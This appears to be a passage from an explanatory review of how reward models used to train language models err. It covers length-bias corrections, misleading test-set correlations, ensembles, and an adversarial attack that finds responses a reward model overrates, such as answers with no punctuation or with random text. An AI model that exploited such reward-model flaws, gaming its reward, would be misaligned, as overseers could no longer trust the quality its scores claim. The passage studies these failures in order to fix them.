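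The theorem rules out a guarantee, but test sets can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. A developer can also estimate the effect of training from the original language model's responses, by giving more weight to those with higher scores. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the original model rarely produces.

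Measuring quality and the other features on the trained model's responses distinguishes the four results by definition. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all the necessary measurements. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others improved quality after optimization, but their papers didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. For the remaining 13, quality wasn't measured after optimization. The survey therefore shows that evidence of success is missing, but it doesn't show that most corrections fail.

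In BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues trained two language models against a corrected reward model. This made answers shorter and less sycophantic than training against the original did, and their quality was equal or slightly higher. They also asked their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag unsupported confidence, the feature that got worse under the length penalty, but their results tables leave out this measure.

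### How a pattern can disappear on one set and return on another

A correlation describes only the responses it was measured on. Suppose the remainder is 0.1(z² − 1), where z is an answer's length in standard deviations from the average. If lengths are normally distributed, the remainder is uncorrelated with length among ordinary answers, and its standard deviation is only 0.14. But at z = 10, which a stepwise search can reach, the remainder is 9.9.

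Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward model with a squared term of this kind. When they moved the test set's average by 1.5 standard deviations without changing the reward model, the estimated coefficient changed from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting the feature lowered true quality with the first estimate and raised it with the second.

Pooling prompts can also hide a pattern. Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' length correction to five reward models on a set of general instructions. With all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer reward models all favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the remaining within-prompt correlation affects which answer it selects.

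Some features, such as triple spaces between words, hardly vary across the test set, so no regression on that set could reveal a preference for them.

Checking optimized responses can also mislead. Best-of-n selects for a high total score, so a winner without the favored features usually has a large remainder. Among the winners, features and remainder will therefore be negatively correlated even if the remainder is perfectly invariant. A fair test has to use all the responses a trained language model produces, not just the highest-scoring ones.

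### Where errors behave like noise

Treating errors as noise can work well on ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same preferences in different random orders. A larger reward model supplied both the preferences and the measure of true quality. On ordinary responses, the disagreement between the two models had a correlation of −0.05 with quality. If both models' errors are independent of quality, their difference should be too, so this is roughly what invariance predicts. The test can't detect errors that the two models share, because those cancel.

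They then trained a language model to write responses that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored low. On these responses, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70. Disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality, up from a quarter of one percent. The first reward model gave both sets of responses similar scores, so its scores would not have revealed the difference.

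The size of the second correlation may partly reflect how disagreement is defined. Just before reporting it, Bukharin and colleagues redefine disagreement as the first score minus a multiple of the second, usually with a multiplier above 1. If they used that definition here, the subtraction itself produces some negative correlation, because the second score tracks quality.

The attack's success is stronger evidence of a pattern. On new prompts, it always found a response that the first reward model rated above average and the larger one rated about two standard deviations or more below average. Ordinary training against the first reward model, continued well past the point of best performance, found such a response on 1.3% of prompts. Against three leading reward models, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Its successful answers included some with no punctuation and some with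 random text in the middle. Neither feature is among the seven that BiasReducer corrects.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that the remaining errors are patternless. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected answers, retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before quality fell. But the attack targets errors that one reward model makes and another doesn't, so its failure is weak evidence about errors that both make.

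### What averaging removes

If reward-model errors were independent noise, averaging several models would remove most of them. Suppose each model's errors have variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k models then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five models cuts the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the rough estimate from the rankings of words and concepts. At that correlation, averaging any number of models would cut the error by at most about 16%.

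How much error the models share depends on how they were trained. In the example of a line fitted to five ratings, refitting to the same ratings gives the same line, so averaging any number of copies changes nothing. Averaging four lines fitted to separate sets of ratings halves the typical error at every length but, like collecting more ratings, leaves the correlations between the errors unchanged. Averaging therefore shrinks a pattern that comes from random slips but keeps its shape, and it doesn't reduce a bias common to all the models. As Fein and colleagues point out, averaging also can't target one feature for removal.

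Neural networks trained on the same data in different orders score responses differently, especially responses unlike the training data. Some developers therefore average the networks' scores and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues argue that this penalty mostly adds noise on ordinary responses, where disagreement is almost unrelated to quality, but becomes useful on the strange responses that their attack produces. They cite five earlier studies in which combining reward models slowed the decline in quality under optimization but did not prevent it.

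### Whether error can be independent of value

Some biases are missing from the list of features because human raters share them. Many people, when asked how much society should spend to save one child with leukemia, say there should be no limit, partly because any other answer sounds callous. If V is what they would choose on reflection, knowing the same budget must treat other patients, then a reward model that learns the "no limit" answer has a large error on every question that puts a price on a life. Comparing the model with more ratings of the same kind would not reveal the error.

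Examples like this have led to a dispute over whether the error should be treated as independent of V. Critics object that writing U = V + e suggests that the score always contains the true judgment, with error added. A badly specified reward model may instead be a different function that happens to agree with V on the training data. If U and V are unrelated functions with equal variance, e has a correlation of −0.71 with V because e is U minus V. Choosing responses with a high U then leaves the average V unchanged, so the entire gain in score is error.

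Defenders concede that independence is a very strong assumption, but they think it is natural to describe U as V plus an error. A reward model may lack a term that belongs in V because that term never mattered in the training data, or it may contain an extra term that rewards tricking the rater. They also argue that U and V agree on the training data because training makes U respond to features that occur there, not by coincidence. Some results may hold under the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of quality.

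The evidence favors the defenders on ordinary responses and the critics on heavily optimized ones. But even the defenders' examples give little support to the idea that the remaining errors are patternless. A missing consideration affects the responses it applies to, and a trick that works on one rater will usually work in many answers, so a searcher could learn to look for both.
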